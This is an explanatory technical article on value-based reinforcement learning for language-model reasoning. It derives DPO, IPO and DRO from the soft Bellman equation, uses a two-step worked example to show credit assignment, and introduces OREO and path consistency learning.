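# Value-based reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning without preference labels, and how it relates to preference optimisation

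## Background: rewards, values and preference pairs

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes solutions, a rule scores them, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. Value-based reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason by estimating how likely a partial solution is to end in a correct answer, and using those estimates to decide which steps the model should take more often. Preference optimisation, the main alternative, learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, labelled to show which is better. Its best-known form is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced and tested on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue.

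In mathematics and programming, a machine can often check the answer, so nobody has to choose between two answers. DPO also has a mixed record on such tasks. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier attempts in which DPO did about as well as plain fine-tuning on worked examples, or worse. Value-based training is still uncommon, however. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, found research concentrated on methods that learn no values.

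### A solution as a series of choices

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Reinforcement learning treats this as a Markov decision process, a standard description of step-by-step choice. The state is the prompt plus all the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old text with that token on the end. For a prompt $x$ and tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$,

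$$s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = y_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = (x, y_1, \dots, y_t).$$

The policy $\pi$ is the language model, which assigns a probability $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ to each possible next token $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The process stops when the model emits an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

The current text and what the model writes next fully determine the next state. A model that writes "24" always gets a text ending in "24", whereas a robot that reaches for a cup may drop it. The only randomness is therefore in the model's own choices. This means that anyone can feed a half-finished solution back to the model and have it finish again any number of times, as Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) do in *VinePPO*. Most reinforcement learning settings do not allow such rewinding. The next state is no longer certain when the model acts on something outside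 itself. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks that Wang and colleagues use, the simulator adds an observation after each action.

An action can also be larger than a token. Wang and colleagues describe a variant in which each action is a whole reasoning step, such as a line working out that 48 / 2 = 24. The probability of a step is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Direct Value Optimization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses steps throughout and separates them with blank lines. The entire answer can even be one action, which *From r to Q* (2024) contrasts with treating each token as an action. Training can locate good or bad choices within the text less precisely when actions are larger.

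### Rewards and verifiers

Reasoning tasks are usually scored with an outcome reward, given once at the end. It is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, and every earlier token gets 0. A verifier, a program that compares the final answer with the known correct one, assigns the reward. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that with these rewards, the average reward equals the probability of success, so a model that maximises reward also maximises its accuracy at the first attempt. This holds if a late reward counts as much as an early one, which is the normal setting for language models. Yang and colleagues note that discounting late rewards would favour shorter answers.

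Verifiers make mistakes, often because of formatting, so a correct answer can score zero if it is not in the expected form. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe, reports that many models did not put their answers in the expected form on the competition problems of the MATH benchmark. Extracting the answer in three ways instead of one sometimes raised reported scores by up to 10 points.

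*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists other sources of reward, including human annotation and automatic feedback such as the result of running the model's code. A reward model, a network trained to imitate human judgements, can also provide the score. Adding a reward model may not help when a verifier exists. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, using the verifier's score alone gave better results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, than combining it with a reward model's score.

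### Values, advantages and credit

An outcome reward grades a finished solution. Values extend the grade to unfinished ones. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the standard definitions:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a\Big],$$

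$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

The value $V$ of a partial solution is the expected reward if the model continues from it in its usual way. The action value $Q$ is the expected reward if the model first adds a particular token or step. The advantage $A = Q - V$ is how much that token or step changes the expected reward. With a 0/1 outcome reward, $V$ is the probability that the solution ends correctly. Because each step determines the next state and intermediate rewards are zero, $Q$ for any step before the last equals $V$ for the resulting text.

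A small example makes this concrete. Suppose a problem allows two opening steps, A and B, and the model picks each with probability 0.5. After A it reaches the correct answer 80% of the time, after B 20% of the time. The values are then 0.8 after A, 0.2 after B, and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 at the start. Choosing A has an advantage of +0.3 and choosing B an advantage of −0.3. Four kinds of complete solution can result:

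| Solution | Probability | Reward | Advantage of opening step | Advantage of the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.40 | 1 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| A, wrong | 0.10 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| B, correct | 0.10 | 1 | −0.3 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| B, wrong | 0.40 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

The total across the steps is always the final reward minus the value at the start. The values determine how that total is divided among the steps, which is the problem of credit assignment. In a solution that opens with A and fails, the opening step keeps its +0.3 and the negative credit goes to later steps.

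It matters because only a few steps in a solution seem to be decisive. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured how the chance of success changed from one step to the next on a subset of MATH problems, and most steps changed it little or not at all. They estimated each chance by having the model finish the partial solution several times and taking the fraction of correct endings. Such estimates are noisy. With sixteen continuations from the state after A, the estimate would typically miss the true 0.8 by about 0.1, a third of the advantage in question.

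Values also depend on the policy, so estimates made early in training go out of date. If training raises the probability of A to 0.8, the value at the start rises to 0.68 and the advantage of A falls to 0.12, even though nothing about A itself has changed.

### The penalty for moving away from the reference policy

Most methods do not maximise reward alone. They keep a fixed copy of the model, usually as it stood before reinforcement learning began, and charge the policy for moving away from it. This copy is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, write the objective both for the whole answer $y$ and token by token:

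$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \beta\,\ell(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\,\ell_t\big)\Big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a piece of text to the reference policy's probability for it. It is written $\ell(y)$ for the whole answer and $\ell_t$ for token $t$. The log-ratio is zero where the two models agree, positive for text that the policy has made more likely and negative for text it has made less likely. Its average over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, hence the name KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The two forms are equal because an answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. A "soft" value includes this penalty along with the reward.

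In the example, suppose the reference policy chooses A and B equally often, and training raises the probability of A to 0.8 without changing the later steps. Expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.68. The KL divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. The change raises the objective from 0.5 to 0.66 when $\beta$ = 0.1, but lowers it to 0.49 when $\beta$ = 1.

Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty partly on the grounds that reward models are accurate only on text like their training data. That problem is smaller with a verifier, but the penalty is also meant to keep the model's answers varied, and that reason still applies. The penalty may also help preserve skills outside the training task. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, lowering $\beta$ let the model drift further, and greater drift usually went with lower average benchmark scores, though one comparison showed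 the opposite.

### What a preference pair records

A preference pair holds a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. To turn such pairs into a training signal, Rafailov and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that each answer has a hidden reward and that the chance of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

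The Bradley-Terry model suits human judges, who disagree with one another, better than it suits a verifier. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the model gives the correct answer a 73% chance of being preferred, whereas a verifier always ranks the correct answer higher. Wang and colleagues accept the model for dialogue, where preferences are the only evidence of quality, but consider it unnecessary where a true reward exists.

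Researchers have made many preference pairs for reasoning tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual practice, in which the model writes several answers to a question and one that reaches the correct result is treated as preferred over the others, without any human preference judgements.

Suppose we draw such pairs from the A/B tree by matching a random correct solution with a random wrong one. In 64% of pairs, the preferred answer opens with A and the rejected one with B. In 4%, the reverse holds. In the remaining 32%, both answers open with the same step, so the pair gives no information about which opening is better. Many pairs together show that A is better, but a single pair records only which complete solution was preferred. It does not record where one solution became worse than the other, or the values of A and B, 0.8 and 0.2.

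Preference pairs over single steps solve part of this problem. A pair that ranks step A above step B assigns credit to the right step, but it records only their order, so it would be the same if their chances of success were 0.8 and 0.79. This is Zhang and colleagues' main argument for values, which put any number of steps on one scale. The argument depends on accurate values, because a wrong estimate can misstate the size of a gap that a pair leaves out.

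Methods that train without preference labels don't need judgements that one answer is better than another, but they still need known answers, tests for code or some other source of reward. For their mathematics experiments, Zhang and colleagues draw on MetaMath, a collection of 395,000 problems. They discard the written solutions but keep the correct answers, which the verifier needs. Wang and colleagues train on GSM8K and MATH, whose problems come with worked solutions, and their ALFWorld data include 3,119 training examples to which other researchers had added written reasoning. Yang and colleagues mention a method, INTUITOR, that rewards a model solely for its own confidence, though a model can be confident in a wrong answer.

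### GRPO, the usual yardstick

New methods in this area generally measure themselves against Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, call it a cornerstone of training models to reason. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a critic, a separate network that predicts values and is typically about as large as the language model. GRPO drops the critic and samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question, 64 in the original experiments. Each answer gets an advantage relative to its group:

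$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\text{SD}_r}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\text{SD}_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in answer $i$ receives the advantage $\hat A_i$. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. A clipping rule removes the incentive for very large changes in a single update. The loss also includes a KL penalty as a separate term.

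The group mean estimates the value of the question before any of the answer is written, but GRPO has no estimate for later states. If half the answers in a group from the A/B tree are correct, every token of a correct answer gets +1 and every token of a wrong answer gets −1, so a solution that opens with A and then fails is penalised for its opening too. This error averages out over many answers. Openings with A receive +1 in 80% of cases and −1 in 20%, an average of +0.6, against −0.6 for B. GRPO therefore pushes the opening step in the right direction on average, but it needs many samples to average out the noise, which value estimates for later states could reduce.

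Using groups also has drawbacks. Gong and colleagues explain that, for a fixed number of answers, a larger group means fewer different questions per update. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

### On-policy and off-policy learning

GRPO and PPO are on-policy methods. They learn from rollouts (complete answers sampled from the current model), which they discard after a few updates. An off-policy method can also learn from answers that an earlier version or a different model produced. Reusing answers saves computing time, much of which goes into generating long solutions.

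Sampling fresh data during training has benefits, however. *DeepSeekMath* compared two ways of fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers. One sampled all the answers from the initial model, and the other sampled them from the current model throughout training. The two did about equally well early on, but sampling from the current model did clearly better later, when that model differed more from the initial one.

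The standard correction for old data is importance sampling, which weights each answer by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated it. Over a whole answer, this ratio is a product of token ratios, so small differences compound. If the current model makes each token of a 1,000-token answer just 1% more likely, the answer's weight is about 21,000, and a few such answers can dominate a batch. Weighting tokens separately avoids this compounding, but Han and Hu show that it gives the gradient of an approximate objective.

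Training called on-policy is rarely fully on-policy. Han and Hu point out that large systems use one program to generate text and another to update the model, and that the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even when the model weights are identical. Systems that generate and train at the same time also add a delay. The *Tulu 3* setup, for example, always trains on the second most recent batch of answers.

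Value-based methods may be able to avoid the weights. The equations that link the value of one state to the value of the next hold for any text, regardless of who wrote it, so a method that fits those equations can use old answers without reweighting them. Yang and colleagues repeat a warning from classical reinforcement learning that errors can compound and the estimates diverge when a neural network learns from off-policy data and uses its own estimate of the next state's value as the target for the current one.

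## How DPO and value-based training follow from the same equation

DPO and value-based methods both maximise reward minus a KL penalty. The optimal policy for this objective satisfies the soft Bellman equation at every step of every answer. DPO sums this equation over each of two whole answers and compares the results, which removes the values from the calculation. Value-based methods keep the values, so they must estimate them.

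### The soft Bellman equation

Suppose that a model has written a partial solution $s$ and that each possible next step $a$ leads to a state $s'$. Let $V^*(s')$ be the soft value of that state under the best possible policy, and assume for now that we know it. The best probabilities for the next step are those that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + V^*(s') - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\Big].$$

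Without the penalty, all the probability would go to the step with the largest $r + V^*$. The penalty makes it costly to abandon the other steps, so the best policy is a reweighted version of the reference policy:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(r(s,a) + V^*(s'))/\beta}}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(r(s,a) + V^*(s'))/\beta}.$$

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a short proof that covers any finite set of choices. The sum above equals $\beta \log Z(s)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. That divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best choice and $\beta \log Z(s)$ is the value it achieves, $V^*(s)$. Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging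 gives the soft Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) - V^*(s') = r(s,a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

The value after the last token is zero, so in principle one can work out every value backwards from the end.

Rearranging the equation gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = r + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$. The right-hand side is the step's advantage, measured in soft values. The best policy therefore makes a step more likely than the reference policy does if the step improves the solution's prospects, and less likely if it harms them.

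The equation holds for every possible step, including those the best policy would rarely take, whereas the ordinary Bellman equation for a given policy holds only on average over that policy's choices. A recorded solution from any source therefore supplies one exact condition per step, so old answers need no reweighting. Wang and colleagues also prove the converse by adapting a 2017 result from a method called path consistency learning. If a policy and a set of values satisfy the equation at all states and for all actions, both are optimal. This justifies training a model by reducing the mismatch between the equation's two sides. However, the guarantee requires the equation to hold at all states, and a training set contains very few of them.

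### Soft values in the A/B tree

Take the A/B tree again, with $\beta$ = 0.5 and the tree's original probabilities as the reference policy. Treating the rest of the solution as a single step gives

$$V^*(\text{A}) = 0.5 \log\big(0.8\,e^{1/0.5} + 0.2\,e^{0}\big) = 0.905, \qquad V^*(\text{B}) = 0.5 \log\big(0.2\,e^{1/0.5} + 0.8\,e^{0}\big) = 0.412,$$

$$V^*(\text{start}) = 0.5 \log\big(0.5\,e^{0.905/0.5} + 0.5\,e^{0.412/0.5}\big) = 0.717.$$

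These numbers are higher than the ordinary values of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 because they describe the best policy, not the reference policy. The best policy is right 88% of the time and pays a penalty of 0.164, which leaves 0.717. The scaled log-ratios follow by subtraction:

| Solution | Probability, reference policy | Probability, best policy | Scaled log-ratio of opening | Scaled log-ratio of the rest | Total |
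|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.40 | 0.705 | +0.188 | +0.095 | +0.283 |
| A, wrong | 0.10 | 0.024 | +0.188 | −0.905 | −0.717 |
| B, correct | 0.10 | 0.176 | −0.305 | +0.588 | +0.283 |
| B, wrong | 0.40 | 0.095 | −0.305 | −0.412 | −0.717 |

Both correct solutions have the same total, so the best policy multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, about 1.76. The correct solution that begins with A is therefore four times as likely as the one that begins with B, both before and after training. But the probability of beginning with A rises from 0.5 to 0.73, because solutions that begin with A are more likely to be correct than those that begin with B.

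### From the equation to DPO

Now add up the soft Bellman equation over all the steps of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the value at the start survives:

$$r(x,y) = V^*(x) + \beta\,\ell^*(y),$$

where $\ell^*(y)$ is the log-ratio of the whole answer under the best policy. In the tree, a correct answer satisfies 1 = 0.717 + 0.283 and a wrong one 0 = 0.717 − 0.717.

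The difficulty is $V^*(x)$. Computing it exactly means summing over every answer the model could possibly give, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) presents this as the reason for comparing two answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers start from the same prompt, so $V^*(x)$ cancels:

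$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell^*(y_w) - \beta\,\ell^*(y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. DPO puts the log-ratios $\ell_\theta$ of the model in training in place of $\ell^*$ and makes the observed preferences as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_w) - \beta\,\ell_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

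Rafailov and colleagues originally derived this loss by treating the whole answer as one action. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_l) - \beta\,\ell_\theta(y_w))$. When the model ranks the pair by a wide margin, the weight is close to 1 if the ranking is wrong and close to 0 if it is right. In their experiments, the model could degenerate without this weight.

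In theory, nothing is lost when $V^*(x)$ cancels, because Rafailov and colleagues show that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. But this means DPO determines only the gap between two answers' implicit rewards, not the level of either, and practitioners have often seen the probability of the preferred answer fall during training.

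*From r to Q* explains this fall. The scaled log-ratio, averaged over the reference policy's answers, equals minus $\beta$ times a KL divergence, so it must turn negative once the policy has moved away from the reference. In the tree, this average is −0.217. Practitioners commonly fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred answers before DPO, which makes its typical answers resemble the preferred ones. The average for the preferred answers then has to fall too. In the paper's summarisation experiments, that average fell with this fine-tuning and showed little trend without it.

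### A language model as a Q-function

The title of *From r to Q* refers to a further claim, that a language model's outputs can already serve as action values. For each possible next token the model computes a number called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The best policy has the same form, with action values in place of logits:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}.$$

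In this notation $Q^*$ also includes the penalty's reference-policy term, so it equals $r + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + V^*(s')$. The paper proves that every set of action values corresponds to exactly one reward function. The logits of any language model, multiplied by $\beta$, are therefore the optimal soft action values for some reward.

The result holds even for a model that has had no reinforcement learning. It holds for some reward, which may have nothing to do with correct answers, and only training can bring that reward closer to the one we want.

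The probabilities also leave the action values in each state undetermined up to a constant. Adding 10 to every logit in a state raises every action value but leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the tree, the best policy chooses A about 2.7 times as often as B, so their values differ by about 0.49, but they could be 0.905 and 0.412 or 10.905 and 10.412. The probabilities therefore rank the next steps without showing how promising the solution is so far. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) nevertheless builds a training method on this reading, in which the language model itself supplies the action values.

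*From r to Q* relates the free parameter to reward shaping, a standard way of moving reward between steps. Reward shaping replaces $r(s,a)$ with $r(s,a) + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. The added terms cancel along an answer, so the best policy and the preferences between whole answers don't change. The scaled log-ratio is one such reshaped reward, with $\Phi = V^*$. The token-by-token log-ratios of a DPO model can therefore serve as an estimate of how much credit each token deserves.

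The evidence that this works is mostly illustrative. Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, was trained to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, the writer had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and was offered 38,000 for an entry-level job. A correct summary of this post was altered to describe an offer of 250,000 and a management position. The log-ratios changed mainly at the altered words, although the training data had only marked whole summaries as better or worse.

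The paper also tests the theory's prediction that searching for likely text under a DPO model amounts to searching for high reward. It uses beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the most likely ones. With five beams, the model's summaries beat the human-preferred ones 10–15% more often than without the search, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 prompts. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and won less often, which the paper interprets as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

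### Two correct answers, one worse opening

Wang and colleagues disagree that DPO assigns credit. They argue that it replaces a condition on every step with a single condition on the total, and so loses the detail that multi-step reasoning needs.

The two correct solutions in the A/B tree have the same total, 0.283, even though the opening contributes +0.188 in one and −0.305 in the other. A verifier scores both solutions 1, so a pair made from them has no winner, and DPO cannot learn from it that A was the better start.

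A large set of pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer, does contain this information. Fitting the totals of all four solutions exactly would also fix their probabilities, and adding the probabilities of the two that begin with A would give the correct value, 0.73. *From r to Q* is correct about this ideal case. But a real problem has far more possible solutions than any training set can contain, and the total for a single solution can be divided among its steps in any way. Suppose the only pair for a problem has a correct solution that begins with B and a wrong one that begins with A. DPO will then tend to make B more likely and A less likely. A method that already had the values after A and B would instead give the wrong solution +0.188 for beginning with A and −0.905 for what followed.

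The natural source for those values is other solutions that passed through similar states. To test whether a model can estimate values well enough to improve on the credit implicit in the totals, Wang and colleagues train a separate value network and compare its estimates with the implicit ones.

Adding more labels for whole answers does not help much. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts DPO to pairs without a winner, but marking the two correct solutions as tied would only confirm that their totals are equal. *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* (2025) combines several correct solutions into a condensed one that keeps the key steps they share, then uses DPO to train the model to prefer this version to the other correct solutions. This ranks correct answers by brevity and by the steps that many solutions share, not by each opening's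 chance of success.

Labels on single steps would address the problem more directly. Some recent preference methods also work token by token. *TokenRatio* (2026), for example, uses a separate normalising term, the counterpart of $Z$, for every partial answer. These terms do not simply cancel as $V^*(x)$ does, because two answers share a prompt but not their later text.

### Labels that never vary

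DPO's loss causes a further problem with verifiers. In the tree, the rewards of a correct and a wrong answer differ by 1, so the best scaled gap between them is also 1. DPO's loss would be lowest at that gap if the correct answer won 73% of comparisons, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. With a verifier, the correct answer wins every comparison, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows past 1.

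Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues analyse the case where one answer always wins. The Bradley–Terry model can then match the data only with an infinite difference in reward, so the best policy under DPO never gives the losing answer, whatever the size of $\beta$. The loss is 0.31 at a scaled gap of 1 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, but it never reaches zero. In practice, training stops while the gap is still finite, but the stopping point depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, not on the KL penalty that was meant to decide it. Human labels can cause the same problem in small datasets. If people prefer an answer 80% of the time but only a few have judged the pair, the recorded preference may well be unanimous.

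Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), has a squared loss with a finite target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big].$$

With $\beta$ = 0.5, IPO's target is a gap of 1 in the unscaled log-ratios, and its loss penalises overshooting as much as falling short by the same amount. Suppose there are only two possible answers, equally likely under the reference policy, and one is always preferred. IPO then gives the preferred answer a probability of 73% at $\beta$ = 0.5 and 62% at $\beta$ = 1, whereas DPO moves it towards 100% in both cases.

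The IPO paper compares the two losses on toy problems with three or four possible actions and no language model. When one action had won all its comparisons, DPO converged on it at every penalty strength tested, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy as the penalty grew. Although this evidence is limited, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which adapts IPO for safety training, repeats the argument as a reason to expect less over-optimisation.

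*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's finite target, which is the same gap for every pair, may be too small to correct a bad ranking in the reference policy. If the reference policy makes a wrong answer ten times as likely as a correct one and $\beta$ = 0.5, a perfect fit still leaves the wrong answer 3.7 times as likely. This is partly an effect of the KL penalty. With outcome rewards and the same $\beta$, the optimal policy under the soft Bellman equation would also leave the wrong answer more likely, by a factor of about 1.4. A smaller $\beta$ solves the problem in both cases.

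### Learning from single answers

In practice, feedback such as a user's thumbs up or down often applies to a single answer. Two methods from 2024 use this feedback without building pairs of answers.

*KTO* (2024), short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each answer. *MR-Align* (2025), which applies KTO to factual accuracy, explains that the loss treats an answer's log-ratio as a gain or loss relative to a baseline, and handles desirable and undesirable answers separately. The idea comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. In the *KTO* paper's experiments, the method matched or outperformed methods that learn from pairs.

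Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, start from the soft Bellman equation summed over an answer. Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), keeps the prompt's value, learns it with a network, and penalises any mismatch between the two sides:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta\,\ell_\theta(y)\big)^2\Big].$$

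One scored answer to a prompt is enough to compute this loss. The optimal policy and value function are provably its only minimum, as long as the data include every answer the reference policy could give. As with IPO, the target is a finite number, so a label that never varies does no harm.

The value matters more here than in GRPO, where the group average mainly reduces noise. If the answers came from another policy, leaving out $V(x)$ or getting it wrong biases the training signal. This bias is Richemond and colleagues' main objection to KTO, which in effect assumes the same value for every prompt in a batch.

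Suppose the reference policy solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, with $\beta$ = 0.5. The soft values are 0.955 and 0.247, so a correct answer should end with a scaled log-ratio of 0.045 on the easy problem and 0.753 on the hard one. A shared baseline of 0.6 would set a target of 0.4 for both, so the model would learn too much from the easy success and too little from the hard one.

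Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored several models' answers to each prompt. Another language model, PaLM 2, preferred DRO's answers to KTO's in 63.4% of cases for a model with 770 million parameters and 57.5% for one with 3 billion. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the value function, because DRO was trained on the numerical scores, while KTO used only whether each score was above the average of its batch. Comparing two versions of DRO is more informative. The version with many values beat the starting model 76.6% of the time, and a version restricted to one value per batch beat it 72.1% of the time.

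Using a single network for both the policy and the value, with the policy's logits also serving as value outputs, lowered the win rate against the starting model from 76.6% to 55.5%. This is a reason for caution about methods that rely on interpreting a language model as a Q-function, although the models were small by current standards and the tests did not involve mathematical reasoning.

### Who supplies the label, and what the loss fits

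Discussions of these methods often merge two separate choices. One is where the label comes from: people, or a model standing in for them, or else a verifier. The other is what the loss fits: a comparison between answers, or a value. Each choice is possible with either option of the other:

| Source of the label | The loss fits a comparison | The loss fits a value |
|---|---|---|
| People, or a model in their place | DPO on preferred and rejected summaries | a value model trained on preference data |
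| Verifier | DPO on pairs of correct and wrong solutions | OREO |

Dropping human labels saves money and avoids disagreements between judges, and DPO can benefit from this as much as any other method. Fitting values may improve credit assignment regardless of who supplied the labels. Comparing DPO trained on human preferences with a value-based method trained on verified answers cannot separate these two effects.

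*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) combines comparisons with automatic labels. In each round, it builds preference pairs from the current model's solutions and trains the next model on them with DPO. It adds a second term that directly raises the probability of the winning solution, to counteract the drop that DPO alone can cause. *V-STaR* (2024) pairs every correct solution to a problem with every incorrect one and uses DPO to train a scorer instead of a solver. The scorer ranks candidate solutions by the probability it assigns to them.

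OREO, from Wang and colleagues, also relies on a verifier, but its loss fits the policy and a value network to the soft Bellman equation without using pairs of responses.

Learning values from preferences is the least familiar combination. In the usual approach to human feedback, preference data train a reward model, and PPO then trains a critic to predict that model's scores. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, argue that the second stage gives the critic no new information, because all its training signals derive from the original preferences. They instead train a value model directly on those preferences. It learns to predict the final score from every partial answer by making each prediction agree with the one a token later. They then freeze the model and use it as the critic in PPO. It predicts ordinary values, which do not include the KL penalty.

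The main training data came from UltraFeedback, so GPT-4 assigned the scores. Training on plain pairs, with +1 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one, gave similar results. On held-out UltraFeedback data, the frozen model's accuracy was 68.1% with Llama 3 8B, compared with 60.6% for a critic trained in the usual way. On HH-RLHF, a separate preference dataset, the figures were 63.3% and 57.5%.

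The benefit to the final model varied with the starting model. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, the method scored 39.2 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 36.3 for PPO, 34.1 for GRPO and 32.6 for DPO. When training started from the base version of the same model, the method scored 11.8 and PPO scored 11.7. Training took 30–45% less time and used 30–40% less GPU memory. All three main benchmarks measure the quality of chat responses, so the results provide little evidence about how well the method works for long mathematical solutions.

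The argument for equivalence is also weak because its proof assumes that the frozen model and a critic trained alongside the policy both estimate the current policy's action values with a small error, but those values change as the policy improves. Huang and colleagues try to allow for this by also giving the value model a sample of the policy's answers to other questions, and they acknowledge that a frozen critic may fail if conditions change a lot during training. The argument is weaker still when there is a verifier, because it can score new answers throughout training and so provide new information to a critic that keeps learning.

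## OREO: training a value network beside the language model

OREO, short for Offline Reasoning Optimization, keeps the values that DPO cancels. It trains the language model and a value network together on a fixed set of solutions that a verifier has scored. The value network predicts a value at every token. Wang and colleagues published the method in December 2024.

### Path Consistency Learning

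OREO adapts Path Consistency Learning (PCL), which Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues introduced in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017). PCL has no reference policy. It rewards the policy for entropy, meaning for keeping its choices random. The best policy and its values then satisfy an equation like the soft Bellman equation, with $\log \pi$ in place of the log-ratio. Nachum and colleagues add this equation up over a window of $d$ consecutive steps and measure how far the two networks are from satisfying it. Without discounting, the error is

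$$C = -V(s_t) + V(s_{t+d}) + \sum_{i=t}^{t+d-1}\big(r(s_i,a_i) - \beta \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\big).$$

Training reduces the square of $C$. A positive $C$ means that the window went better than $V(s_t)$ predicted, so the update makes the window's actions more likely and raises $V(s_t)$. The equation holds along any path, so PCL learns from stored runs as well as new ones. PCL trains its value network to estimate the values of the best policy, which stay the same throughout training, whereas an ordinary critic estimates the values of the current policy, which change as the policy does. Nachum and colleagues also describe a version in which one network supplies both the policy and the values.

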